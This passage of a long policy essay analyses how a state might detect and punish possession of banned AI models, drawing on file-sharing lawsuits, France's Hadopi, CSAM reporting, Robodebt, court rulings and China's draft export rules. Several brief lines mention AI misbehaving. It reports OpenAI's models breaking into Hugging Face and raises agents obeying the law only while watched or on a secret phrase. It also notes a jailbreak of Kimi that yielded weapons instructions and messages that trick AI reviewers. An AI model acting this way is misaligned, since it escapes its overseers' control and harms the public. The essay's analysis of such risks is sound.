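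Some uses of a model do produce network traffic that can be monitored. A person who uses a phone to reach a model on a home machine sends traffic between the two devices. A model that works as an agent, browsing websites or sending emails, has to go online, and site operators may notice that it works faster and for longer than a human, though many lawful programs do too. But a model can write, code, translate and answer questions offline.

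The state would then have to detect the model on the machine itself. An encrypted model ordinarily has to be decrypted before it can run, and that is the best moment for client-side scanning, because a scanner in the operating system could look for the model in memory. But this works only on a machine with the scanner installed, and a determined holder would use an old computer without one. Power use would reveal little, and apart from a camera aimed at the user, like Bostrom's tag, the state has few other ways to detect the model.

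### Judging people by what they produce

The state could instead look for signs of AI use in people's output. A programmer who suddenly writes five times as much code, or a one-person firm that answers thousands of customers a day, is probably using AI. Software can compare people's output with their own past work and their colleagues' work, which would once have taken many inspectors.

Detecting AI-assisted work is a poor way to find users of banned models when lawful AI is common. Suppose that in a city of a million adults, 500,000 use a permitted model and another 1,000 use only a banned one. Even a perfect detector would list 501,000 people, of whom one in 501 was breaking the law. The state could cross off everyone with an account at a licensed service, but a violator could open an account too and would then have an innocent explanation for any AI-assisted work.

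A consolidator could require licensed models to include a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words that software can detect, and treat AI-written text without one as suspicious. But it would still need to distinguish unmarked AI text from human writing. OpenAI withdrew its detector in 2023, after reporting that it identified only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. Detectors have improved since then, but they do worse on text that a person has rewritten.

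Content that permitted models refuse to produce would be stronger evidence that someone had used a banned model. After Mindgard bypassed Kimi's safeguards, for example, the model gave instructions for making bombs and nerve agents. A document like that would at least justify a closer look at its author, but few people would show it to anyone, so the state would first have to find it on their device or in their messages.

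If the consolidator banned all AI for ordinary people, unusual productivity would stand out more. A translator who went from 3,000 words a day to 30,000 would soon attract attention, but one who went from 3,000 to 4,000 would seem to be having a good year, and could spend the hours saved on something else.

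## What happens after an alert: errors, investigations and penalties

A state with scanners, meter readings and network logs would have a long list of people who might hold a banned model. Some of them would be innocent, and officials would still have to work out which ones, gather proof against the others and make them give up the model.

### How many alerts are right

Imagine a country with 250 million adults, 1 million of whom hold a banned model. Its detector flags 90% of the holders and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. One scan of the whole population produces:

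- 1 million × 0.90 = 900,000 true alerts
- 249 million × 0.01 = 2.49 million false alerts

Only about 27% of the alerts are correct, because the base rate (the share of the population breaking the ban) is so low that even a small error rate among the innocent produces most of the alerts. If each alert takes an officer ten hours to check, checking them all would take about 17,000 officers a full year. That is more than the number of FBI special agents but only about 2% of American police officers, so a rich state could manage it once.

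Fewer false positives would help much more than a higher catch rate. If the detector found every holder but still flagged 1% of the innocent, the share of correct alerts would rise only to 29%. If it flagged 0.01% of the innocent, 97% of its alerts would be correct, and checking them would take about 4,600 officer-years.

The alerts also get less reliable as the ban succeeds, because fewer holders remain to be found:

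| Remaining holders | Alerts that are right, 1% false positives | Alerts that are right, 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 27% | 97% |
| 100,000 | 3.5% | 78% |
| 10,000 | 0.4% | 26% |

Client-side scanning makes almost no errors of this kind when it finds an exact copy of a known file. These errors arise with altered models and with indirect evidence such as purchases, electricity use or unusual productivity.

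A second test can remove most of the false alerts if its errors have different causes from the first test's. Suppose it has the same error rates and the state runs it on everyone the first test flagged. If the errors are independent, 810,000 true alerts and 24,900 false ones remain, so 97% of the alerts are correct. But some innocent people may fail both tests for the same reason. For example, someone who runs a lawful translation model on a large graphics card has a purchase record, an electricity bill and a file that all look suspicious. If this happens to half of the innocent people the first test flagged, about 1.26 million false alerts remain and only 39% of the alerts are correct.

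If a state had one AI agent review another's alerts, the reviewer might repeat many of the original mistakes. Kolt points out that companies are likely to build legal AI agents on a handful of base models, so agents that look different may make highly correlated decisions.

If scans ran daily and each day's errors were independent, even the detector with 0.01% false positives would flag 3.6% of innocent adults within a year (1 − 0.9999^365). That is about 8.9 million people, and checking them would take some 45,000 officer-years. In practice many errors would repeat, because the same lawful file would trigger a false alert every day, and the state could clear that file once and ignore it afterwards. The number of innocent people flagged each year would be between 24,900 and 8.9 million, depending on how often people's files and habits change.

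### Lawsuits against file-sharers

When the American record industry began suing file-sharers in September 2003, it could collect their IP addresses cheaply with software, but getting their names took longer. At first, a court clerk could issue a subpoena to the internet provider without a judge's approval. In December 2003 an appeals court ruled that the law did not allow this, so the industry had to sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask a judge to order the provider to identify the customer.

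Most of the roughly 35,000 people the recording industry pursued over five years settled for a few thousand dollars. The Pew Research Center estimated that about 35 million American adults were downloading music in 2003. At 7,000 cases a year and $4,000 per settlement, the average downloader faced an expected penalty of about 80 cents a year. Heavy sharers faced a higher risk because the industry targeted them. Only a few defendants took their cases to a jury verdict. One, Jammie Thomas-Rasset, ended up owing $222,000 for 24 songs.

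The lawsuits frightened people for a while. In Pew's surveys, the share of internet users who said they downloaded music fell from 29% in spring 2003 to 14% at the end of the year, then rose to 22% by early 2005. Some of the fall may have been people lying to pollsters. A 2006 study by Sudip Bhattacharjee and colleagues tracked more than 2,000 file-sharers directly and found that most cut back, especially those who had shared the most, but plenty of music remained available. By the research firm BigChampagne's counts, the number of people on file-sharing networks at any moment roughly doubled worldwide between 2003 and 2005.

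Some of the industry's targets were innocent. In 2003 it dropped a case against Sarah Ward, a 66-year-old sculptor accused of sharing rap songs, because her Macintosh could not run the file-sharing program. In 2008 researchers at the University of Washington showed how easily such errors could happen. They entered the IP addresses of their department's printers in the lists that file-sharing networks use to find other users, and the printers were sent copyright complaints. Anyone could have framed a neighbour in the same way.

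### Warnings by email in France

France tried to make the later steps take little work too. A 2009 law set up an authority called Hadopi, which sent automated warnings to internet subscribers. Contractors for the music and film industries collected IP addresses on file-sharing networks, and internet providers matched them to customers. A first detection led to an email, and a second within six months led to another email and a registered letter. After a third, the authority could refer the case to a prosecutor, and a judge could impose a fine of up to €1,500.

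The law avoided the problem of proving who had used the computer by making it an offence to leave one's connection unsecured. The first person a court convicted, in 2012, had to pay €150 for songs that his wife said she had downloaded. Parliament had wanted to let the authority cut off people's internet access by itself, but the Constitutional Council ruled that only a judge could do that.

By mid-2014 Hadopi had sent about 3.2 million first warnings and 330,000 second ones, but had referred only a little over 100 cases to prosecutors. According to French press reports in 2020, it had sent about 13 million warnings in total. By then it had cost €82 million of public money and led to about €87,000 in fines.

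Hadopi regarded the small number of repeat cases as a sign that the warnings worked, which may be partly true. But it monitored only peer-to-peer networks, so subscribers who switched to streaming or direct downloads also disappeared from its data. A 2014 study by the economist Brett Danaher and colleagues found that French iTunes sales rose by more than 20% relative to comparison countries. The rise began while the public was hearing about the law, well before the first warning went out. A survey of 2,000 French internet users, published by Michael Arnold and colleagues the same year, found no significant deterrent effect and some evidence that users moved to unmonitored channels.

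A consolidator could copy much of the French system to police downloads of banned models. It could hold account holders responsible for anything downloaded over their connection and send millions of warnings at almost no cost. As in France, the result might be fewer casual users and an unknown number who had found another route.

### Child abuse material and the CyberTipline

The United States already bans possession of one kind of file, child sexual abuse material, and almost everyone supports the ban. Federal law requires online companies that become aware of such material to report it to the CyberTipline. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit, runs it and passes the reports to police. Much of the detection is automatic. By the end of 2025, NCMEC had shared the hashes of more than 12.1 million files with 78 companies, according to its *2025 CyberTipline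 Report*.

The CyberTipline received 36.2 million reports in 2023, 20.5 million in 2024 and 21.3 million in 2025. The fall in 2024 doesn't mean that abuse declined, because NCMEC had begun to bundle reports of the same viral content, according to the advocacy group Fight the New Drug. NCMEC also says that wider use of end-to-end encryption contributed to a 19% drop in reporting that year, according to Scripps News' *As teen sextortion surges, US tech companies' choices make abuse harder*. Meta's platforms filed nearly 11 million reports in 2025, while Apple filed 296.

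Most of the reports concern users in other countries. About 2 million of the 2025 reports led to the United States, where 61 regional task forces do most of the investigating. *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 66 people, including police officers, prosecutors and staff at NCMEC and the online platforms. It cites NCMEC's figure that only 49% of the 2022 reports were actionable. The others gave police too little information or concerned images that many people had already reported. In 2023 the task forces received 908,762 reports, of which NCMEC considered about 74% actionable, so reports that lead to the United States may be actionable more often than average.

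Between 5% and 7.6% of reports to the task forces lead to an arrest, according to two estimates, one from testimony to Congress and the other from a single officer. An employee of a nonprofit told the researchers that a platform can detect and report a file in milliseconds, but an investigation takes months.

Newer figures from Indiana give a lower rate of arrests per tip. Giant FM, a local broadcaster, reported that the state's task force received 29,635 tips in 2025, carried out 3,164 investigations and made 499 arrests. That is one arrest for every 59 tips, although some investigations may not have started with a tip and several tips may concern the same person. Tips rose 38% in a year. The task force grew 11%, from 470 to 520 officers, between January 2025 and February 2026, according to radio station WIBC.

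Other states have had similar trouble keeping up. The Idaho Attorney General's Office had a backlog of more than 1,400 tips in January 2023, and its unit had made 13 arrests the year before. In North Carolina, tips have risen elevenfold since 2019, to more than 52,000, according to Urgente24's *La IA multiplicó el abuso sexual infantil online*, which summarizes a 2026 Bloomberg investigation. OJJDP's *Internet Crimes Against Children Task Force Program*, a Justice Department web page, shows federal funding of $37.7 million in fiscal 2021 and $39.9 million in fiscal 2024, a smaller rise than inflation.

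### Why more officers would not be enough

Grossman and colleagues conclude that the central difficulty is choosing which reports to investigate. Two reports may each describe a person who uploaded a single image, and the officer can't tell from them which one leads nowhere and which would reveal that the uploader is abusing a child. *Challenges in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Shah, 2024), a shorter account, describes a detective's morning. The detective spends half an hour on a video before noticing that "bobthecat4" is almost certainly "bobthecat3", whom a colleague is already investigating. The detective spends another 15 minutes on three copies of a well-known meme that meets the legal definition of abuse material but that people share as a joke.

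Automated detection can slow down the investigation that follows. Some American courts have ruled that police need a warrant to open a file if nobody at the company has looked at it, even when its hash matches a known image of child abuse. Getting a warrant can take days or weeks, and automatic reports often lack the details needed to apply for one, according to The Decoder's *Using AI to detect and report child abuse material*. A company that removes its human reviewers to save money can therefore create more work for the police than it saves itself.

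Courts have so far treated the companies' searches as private because they are voluntary. If NCMEC or the police told a company what to look for, the company might become an agent of the government, and judges might exclude the evidence it found. This rule would apply to a compulsory scanner for banned models in the United States, and a consolidator would have to change the law or the courts.

Companies also have reason to report too much. At a trial in New Mexico, where state officials had described many of Meta's tips as "trash", a Meta executive blamed federal reporting law for the volume of tips (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial*). The commander of North Carolina's task force told Bloomberg that automated systems report teenagers who swear at each other in video games for soliciting sex from a minor. A host that could lose its licence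 for missing a banned model would probably also report every doubtful case.

Police may be unable to act on an alert even when it is correct. Amazon's AI division sent more than a million reports in 2025, after scanning data it had collected to train its models. Amazon said the reports it filed in the first half of the year were all matches with known abuse material, according to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. But the reports named no suspects or locations, and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) told the Senate that police could not act on any of them, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. NCMEC says Amazon's reports have improved since.

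### What AI could do with the alerts

Much of the work in these cases is clerical, and AI could do a lot of it. Software could have linked the two "bobthecat" accounts, recognised the meme and put both aside before the detective arrived. Grossman and colleagues recommend improvements of this kind, such as checking whether an uploader's IP address has also appeared on networks known for sharing abuse material. They attribute the slow progress largely to NCMEC's difficulty paying and keeping engineers, a problem a well-funded consolidator would not have.

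In the example of 3.39 million alerts, suppose an AI reviewer dismissed nine out of ten false alerts and kept all the true ones. That would leave 1.15 million alerts, which would take about 5,700 officer-years to check instead of 17,000. But the AI reviewer is a second test, so it can achieve this only if it doesn't share the detector's mistakes.

AI can also draft applications for search warrants, and reviewing them would take fewer judges than one might expect. At 15 minutes each, 3.39 million applications would take about 850,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for roughly 420 judges. American courts have tens of thousands of judges. But it is doubtful that 15 minutes with a fluent, machine-written application would be a real check, and a judge in a hurry might approve nearly all of them.

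A state could go further and let AI decide the cases. Kolt reports that some US federal judges have already used AI to research case law and draft opinions, and he cites research both for and against its reliability as a judge. A state could start with minor offences, where the penalty is small and the facts are simple. Such a system might have appealed to the Prohibition-era courts, which cleared their backlog by giving light sentences in return for guilty pleas.

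### Penalties without a visit

Speed cameras need little human work partly because legislators simplified the offence. In many places the law makes the car's owner liable regardless of who was driving and treats the violation as a civil matter with a modest fine, so the state doesn't need to identify the driver or hold a criminal trial.

A 2010 Cochrane review of 35 studies by Cecilia Wilson and colleagues found that speed cameras cut the share of drivers who were speeding by 14% to 65%, and crashes near the cameras by 8% to 49%. The reviewers rated the quality of the studies as moderate at best, but the effects were nearly all in the same direction. Automated fines can therefore change behaviour when people expect the camera to catch them. The effect is local, though, and drivers who know where the cameras are can speed elsewhere. To prevent similar evasion, a ban on AI models would need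 surveillance with almost no gaps.

Automated fines also reproduce the detector's errors. In Baltimore, an audit found that more than 10% of speed-camera tickets in 2012 were wrong, and a newspaper found that one had gone to a driver stopped at a red light. The city switched the cameras off the next year.

Other penalties need even less contact with the offender. China's courts keep a blacklist of people who have not paid court-ordered debts, and booking systems block them from buying certain plane and train tickets. By the end of 2018 these systems had blocked about 17.5 million flight purchases and 5.5 million train purchases. In February 2022 Canadian banks froze more than 200 accounts linked to protests in Ottawa. They did this without court orders, under emergency powers that a federal court later ruled the government had used unlawfully. A consolidator could similarly block a holder's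 payments, cancel their internet service or, where smart meters allow it, cut off their electricity remotely.

A state could also disable devices. In 2009 Microsoft banned modified Xbox consoles, as many as a million by press estimates, from its online service without having to visit anyone's home or take anyone to court. But the banned consoles could still play games offline. A banned model on a computer without remote controls would likewise keep working after its owner lost access to the internet. Only chips that need a regularly renewed licence to run would stop working.

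### When somebody has to go to the door

Remote penalties put effective pressure on most of the population, because most people depend on banks, phones and online services. A fine that grows every day until the owner hands in a registered chip would probably bring in a large share of those chips, and the state could check that each one had arrived. It couldn't confirm that all copies of a model had been deleted, because software that reports deletions can't detect copies on computers it can't reach.

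The state would have to send officers to seize an undeclared chip, search for a hidden drive or arrest someone who ignored the fines. If remote penalties persuaded 80% of the 900,000 holders the state had detected to comply, 180,000 would remain. At 40 officer-hours each, including the search and the examination of whatever the officers found, visiting them would take 3,600 officer-years. The state could manage that, but the group would include the people who had hidden their copies best, and many searches would find nothing. Imprisonment would be harder to scale, because jailing all 180,000 at once would add about a tenth to the population of American prisons and jails.

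### Punishing on the alert alone

A state could avoid most of this work by fining everyone the detector flags without investigating. In the first example, that would save about 17,000 officer-years, or $1.7 billion at $50 an hour, but the state would fine 2.49 million innocent people.

Stigler's objection was that wrongful punishment weakens the reason to obey. How much it does so depends on the difference between the risk a holder runs and the risk an innocent person runs. The table gives the fine that would deter a hobbyist who gains $500 a year from a banned model. It assumes at most one fine a year and independent errors:

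| Detector | Innocent people fined per year | Fine needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 1% false positives, one scan a year | 2.5 million | $560 |
| 0.01% false positives, daily scans | 8.9 million | $520 |
| 1% false positives, daily scans | 243 million | $19,600 |

Deterrence fails only in the last case, because nearly everyone pays the fine whether they obey or not. In the other two, the state could punish millions of innocent people every year and still give the hobbyist a good financial reason to delete the model. A consolidator that cared only about compliance would therefore gain a lot by tolerating wrongful fines, as long as its detector was reasonably accurate and people didn't stop cooperating in other ways.

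The Australian government's Robodebt scheme, which began in the mid-2010s, did something similar with welfare payments. It compared benefit records with tax records, spread people's yearly income evenly over the year, and demanded repayment from anyone who couldn't show that their earnings had been uneven. Officials had previously reviewed about 20,000 cases a year, and at its peak the automated system started about that many in a week. The method was unlawful, and the judge who approved a settlement in 2021 put the wrongful claims at about A$1.76 billion against some 433,000 people.

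A state that made the accused prove their innocence would leave people wrongly accused of keeping a banned model with almost no defence, because nobody can prove that they don't have a copy of a file somewhere. Someone wrongly accused of holding a chip can invite an inspector to search the house, and Robodebt's targets could at least look for old payslips and bank statements.

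## Whether a ban can be kept up: enforcers, the public and other states

The Australian government abandoned Robodebt's method in November 2019, after a debtor sued and the government conceded that its demand had no legal basis. Some government employees had warned their managers years earlier. The software had done what its designers intended, but the scheme also needed officials who would run it and courts that would allow it. A ban on AI models would need both for decades, and would also need other countries to stop supplying what it forbids.

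### Officers who can refuse

Governments that search homes or read letters have had to employ people to do it, and those people can refuse, leak what they know or take bribes, as many Prohibition agents did. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this dependence helps tie governments to the interests of the people they rule. Police and soldiers can refuse particular orders, and if a government does too much harm to the population they come from, they may overthrow it or stand aside while others do.

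Patel's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* gives the example of the East German border guards who did not shoot at the crowds the night the Berlin Wall opened in 1989. Harald Jäger, the officer in charge at one crossing, opened it on his own authority because his superiors gave him no clear instructions and the crowd kept growing. A single insider can also expose a secret programme. Edward Snowden, a contractor, told journalists in 2013 that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, and Congress ended the practice in 2015.

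Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to automate much of this work. If a government can control its AI systems, they won't take bribes, build up power of their own or object on grounds of conscience. Fewer people could leak, too. If one insider in 10,000 went to the press each year, a force the size of the Stasi, with 90,000 employees, would average nine leaks a year, while a team of 500 engineers running an AI system would average one every 20 years.

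This argument is about the future, and it applies to some jobs sooner than others. Software can already read messages and payment records, but no robot can yet search a flat for a hidden drive. But AI could weaken the check long before robots replace police officers. In the previous section's example, visiting every holder who ignored remote penalties took 3,600 officer-years. A consolidator could choose that many officers for their loyalty and pay them well.

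Developers can't yet guarantee the control that the argument assumes, as OpenAI found in July when its models broke into Hugging Face. A message that tricks one AI reviewer into closing a case may also work on every copy of that reviewer, whereas a bribe sways only the officer who takes it.

Leaving the final decision to a person may not preserve the check. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems that governments use, from number-plate cameras in the United States to a policing platform in China. They found that human oversight failed where users did not follow the rules for it, and that splitting a system among several organizations made it hard to hold anyone accountable. Such weaknesses appeared in democracies as well as autocracies. The study can't show how common they are, because it covers only six cases, chosen partly because public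 documentation was available.

### Government AI that refuses unlawful orders

Some legal scholars want AI agents to be designed to refuse illegal orders. *Law-Following AI* (O’Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that agents in high-stakes government jobs should obey their superiors only within the law, including the core of constitutional and criminal law. Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law Following AI* adds that such agents would refuse to use illegal means to carry out a lawful order. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that the proposal builds on the existing law of agency, which requires human agents to obey the law whatever their employer wants.

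The alternative is what these scholars call an "AI henchman", which is loyal to its superior and has no fear of prison. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) imagine AI agents at the tax authority that pick political opponents for audits and leave no record of the decision. Others might hack into citizens' devices without a warrant. Lawsuits afterwards would be a weak remedy, because American law gives the government and its officials broad immunity. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress fund government AI agents only if they pass a test of whether they follow the law.

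They admit that much remains unsolved. An agent might obey the law only while watched, or stop obeying it when given a secret phrase. Someone also has to decide how an agent should act when the law is unclear. For example, an agent that had accepted the secret court's reading of "relevant" would have collected everyone's phone records for the National Security Agency.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out another gap: laws written for humans may not cover acts that become harmful only when AI does them at great speed or scale. For example, looking up one number plate is ordinary police work, but AI agents that look up every plate every day are tracking the whole population, possibly without breaking any law.

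These proposals would do little to stop a possession ban, because a ban properly passed by the legislature would itself be the law. A law-following agent would refuse to search a phone without a warrant, but it would carry out every lawful search. It would never let a student off because the rule seemed foolish, the way police and jurors often did with offenders under Prohibition. O'Keefe and colleagues list enforcing public law at scale among the benefits of their proposal.

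### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A company that supplies AI can also refuse to let a state use it for mass surveillance. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic would not drop contract terms that ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Governments had previously used that label only for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). The decision threatened a contract worth up to $200 million and Anthropic's business with other military suppliers.

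The government had relied on two laws, so Anthropic brought two cases, and the courts reached opposite results. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, in California, permanently blocked one designation as illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

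The law in the Washington case covers manipulation of a product by "any person", while the law in the California case covers only manipulation by adversaries, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The judges, who split 2–1, therefore didn't need to find that Anthropic meant harm. They said the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They relied on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude. They also cited occasions when the model had reportedly refused government tasks, although Anthropic had later resolved these, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

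Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case. The government opposed this on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) predicted that the court would probably rehear the case, since it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

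Anthropic's refusal kept its own models out of the disputed uses, but the Pentagon could still turn to other AI. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September 11 the department was close to moving all of its classified AI work to other models. The Washington ruling also sets an awkward precedent for law-following AI, because if officials can treat built-in refusals as a security risk, they could say the same of a model that refused unlawful orders.

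Patel admires Anthropic's stand for the norm it sets, but he expects such refusals to stop mattering soon. He thinks the best models of early 2027 may be capable of mass surveillance, and that open-weight models will match them by late 2027 or 2028. The government could then run one of those, since it needs only a model that can take notes on a camera feed.

This seems right, and his dates may even be too late. Open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, and their refusals are easy to train away. Because models are easy to copy and alter, they are hard to withhold from a government as well as hard to ban. A consolidator could outlaw open-weight models for everyone else and use its own copies to search for people who kept theirs.

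### What American courts would allow

Patel believes that once the technology is available, only the political expectation that Americans don't build a surveillance state stands in the way of one. That leaves out the courts, which would be a serious obstacle to enforcing a possession ban in the United States. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. In *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), it rejected roadblocks where police stopped drivers without suspicion to look for drugs. A compulsory scanner on every computer would resemble those roadblocks, although the government could reply that it was preventing a catastrophe, much as airport searches prevent hijackings.

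The law also protects some of the indirect evidence of hidden chips, such as heat and electricity use. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that police conducted a search, and so needed a warrant, when they pointed a thermal camera at a house to look for heat from cannabis lamps. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that a city conducted a search when it collected smart-meter readings from homes every 15 minutes. The court allowed the readings, partly because the city wasn't using them to prosecute anyone. In late 2025 a California judge, applying a state privacy law, stopped Sacramento's power company from giving customers' electricity data to the police in bulk.

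Judges may tighten these rules as AI makes surveillance cheaper, provided the courts remain independent. In *Carpenter*, the case on phone location records, the Supreme Court stressed how cheap and easy such tracking was compared with older methods, and later courts may reason the same way. But the justices split 5–4 in both *Kyllo* and *Carpenter*, so a few new appointments could lead the Court to rule the other way.

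A ban on models also raises questions about free speech that a ban on chips doesn't. The Supreme Court ruled in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that a state could not punish a man for keeping obscene films at home, but in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) it let states ban the possession of child sexual abuse material. Judges would have to decide which of these two kinds of material a model resembles more. In a dispute over encryption software, an appeals court held in 2000 that source code counts as speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. People can't read model weights that way, so the weights have a weaker claim to protection. Courts have also allowed restrictions on code because of what it does, which suggests that a ban on models with a proven dangerous ability would be more likely to survive in court than a ban on all models.

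### Towns, firms and voters

Local politicians can remove some of the sensors. Flock Safety runs number-plate cameras for American police departments, which can share their data with each other. Its system is one of the six that Sania and colleagues compared. Austin, Texas, let its contract with Flock lapse in 2025 after residents objected. Evanston, Illinois, ended its contract the same year after state officials found that Flock had given federal border agents access to Illinois data.

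AI appears to have provoked some of this resistance, because people have more reason to object to a camera network once someone can search all of it. But most of the cameras remain, and towns are removing the sensors that would be least useful for finding banned models. Residents can take down a camera on their own street much more easily than they can stop a bank from handing over payment records.

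Companies that use the banned models would also resist a ban. Suppose ten million workers each save one hour a week with these models, and an hour is worth $50. Over 50 working weeks, losing the models would cost their employers $25 billion. If a permitted model saved nine tenths as much time, the loss would fall to $2.5 billion, so a consolidator has a strong reason to offer good substitutes. Switching also takes time. The Pentagon gave itself until September 30, about seven months after Hegseth's announcement, to stop using Anthropic's products.

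A ban would cost more as AI became more capable, because firms would rely on models for more of their work. The public's willingness to accept the ban would depend on what people thought it prevented. If someone used an open-weight model to design a pathogen that caused a pandemic, voters might then accept house searches that they would reject today.

All of this assumes that courts can overrule the government and that voters can replace it. A consolidator that controlled the courts could order the scanner and ignore the town councils, but it would still need some cooperation from the public. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even tax collection depends on people mostly complying without force, and that autocrats have to worry about uprisings.

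They expect AI to erode that leverage as well. A government that taxed AI companies instead of wages would need its citizens less, much as some oil states do, and it could use AI to predict and prevent protests. Oil states give this some support, but no government yet raises most of its money from AI.

In a democracy, however, a leader would have to get past the courts and the voters before installing a scanner on every device, so the leader couldn't use the scanner to defeat them. Other, cheaper kinds of monitoring could help the leader do that by identifying opponents.

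### Supply from other countries

Even a consolidator that overcame every domestic obstacle would control only its own territory. Bostrom pairs surveillance with global governance because the two deal with different actors. Better policing lets a state stop its own residents, but it can't stop residents of a country that doesn't police them, or a foreign government that wants the dangerous technology for itself. In his thought experiment, a country that let people make nuclear bombs from glass and batteries would also endanger its neighbours.

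A consolidator that fears an engineered virus may be unable to tolerate even one foreign user of a banned model. When hardware leaves a country, it at least stops running there, as happened with many of China's cryptocurrency-mining rigs in 2021, but one foreign website can supply a model file to the whole world.

The more countries a ban depends on, the more likely it is that at least one will defect. If 20 countries can train and publish capable models, and each independently has a 90% chance of keeping to the ban in a given year, the chance that all 20 comply that year is 12% (0.9^20). If each country's chance is 99%, the chance that all 20 comply rises to 82%.

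### China's draft export rules

China publishes many of the strongest open-weight models, so no global ban could work without it. On October 16 two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, many of them related to AI, to the list of those whose export China prohibits or restricts. The newsletter ChinaTalk (2026) analyzed the draft. Developers would need a licence to export a model's weights, source code or other core technology if the model crossed any one of three thresholds:

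| Threshold | Chinese models above it, October 2026 |
|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP of training | None released; the largest used about 2 × 10^25 |
| 2 trillion parameters | Four since mid-2024, including Kimi K3 |
| Among the world's top ten in public evaluations | Unclear, because rankings disagree and the draft names no ranking body |

China's draft rule would help an American consolidator, since it could reduce the supply of new open-weight models from their main source. ChinaTalk attributes the draft to Beijing's wish to protect intellectual property and state security. The two governments therefore share an interest in keeping the most advanced Chinese weights from spreading, though for different reasons. But China also stands to lose from such a rule, because openness has won its developers users and trust around the world.

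But the overlap is narrow. The draft would control exports but leave Chinese companies free to hold and run the same models at home, and Beijing could grant export licences freely whenever it wanted more foreign users. The American restrictions on chip sales likewise limit what Chinese developers can use without limiting American ones. Each government is trying to keep its advantages from the other, while an agreement like MIRI's would require both to give up some of their own.

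The rules would also leave many capable models available. They exempt technology that is already public, so sharing existing copies of Kimi K3 would remain legal. ChinaTalk notes that this gives developers a reason to rush out new models before the rule is final, and that they could keep later ones just under two trillion parameters. The private cluster that MIRI's draft would permit can hold about 1.3 trillion parameters at one byte each. Any model that such a cluster could run at that precision would therefore fall below the size threshold, and Chinese developers could keep publishing it, although the top-ten threshold might cover some of these models.

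The ministries took comments until November 15, and the final list may differ from the draft. Since October 16, exporters have had to register any transfer of the listed technologies in advance, and this requirement lasts until the revised list comes into force. The registration form asks about exports made without a contract. According to ChinaTalk, this may refer to publishing a model openly, which would give Beijing a record of releases before it decided whether to license them.

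AI is likely to make agreement between states harder. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to adopt AI under pressure from rivals, because a government that relied on people for defence or economic planning could fall behind. The more useful AI becomes, the more a country would lose by giving it up, especially if a foreign consolidator kept its AI. Better monitoring can reassure governments that others are complying with a ban, but only after they have agreed to one. A consolidator with a large enough lead in AI might instead force other countries to comply through sanctions, sabotage or war, but those countries would have reason to resist before the lead grew that large.
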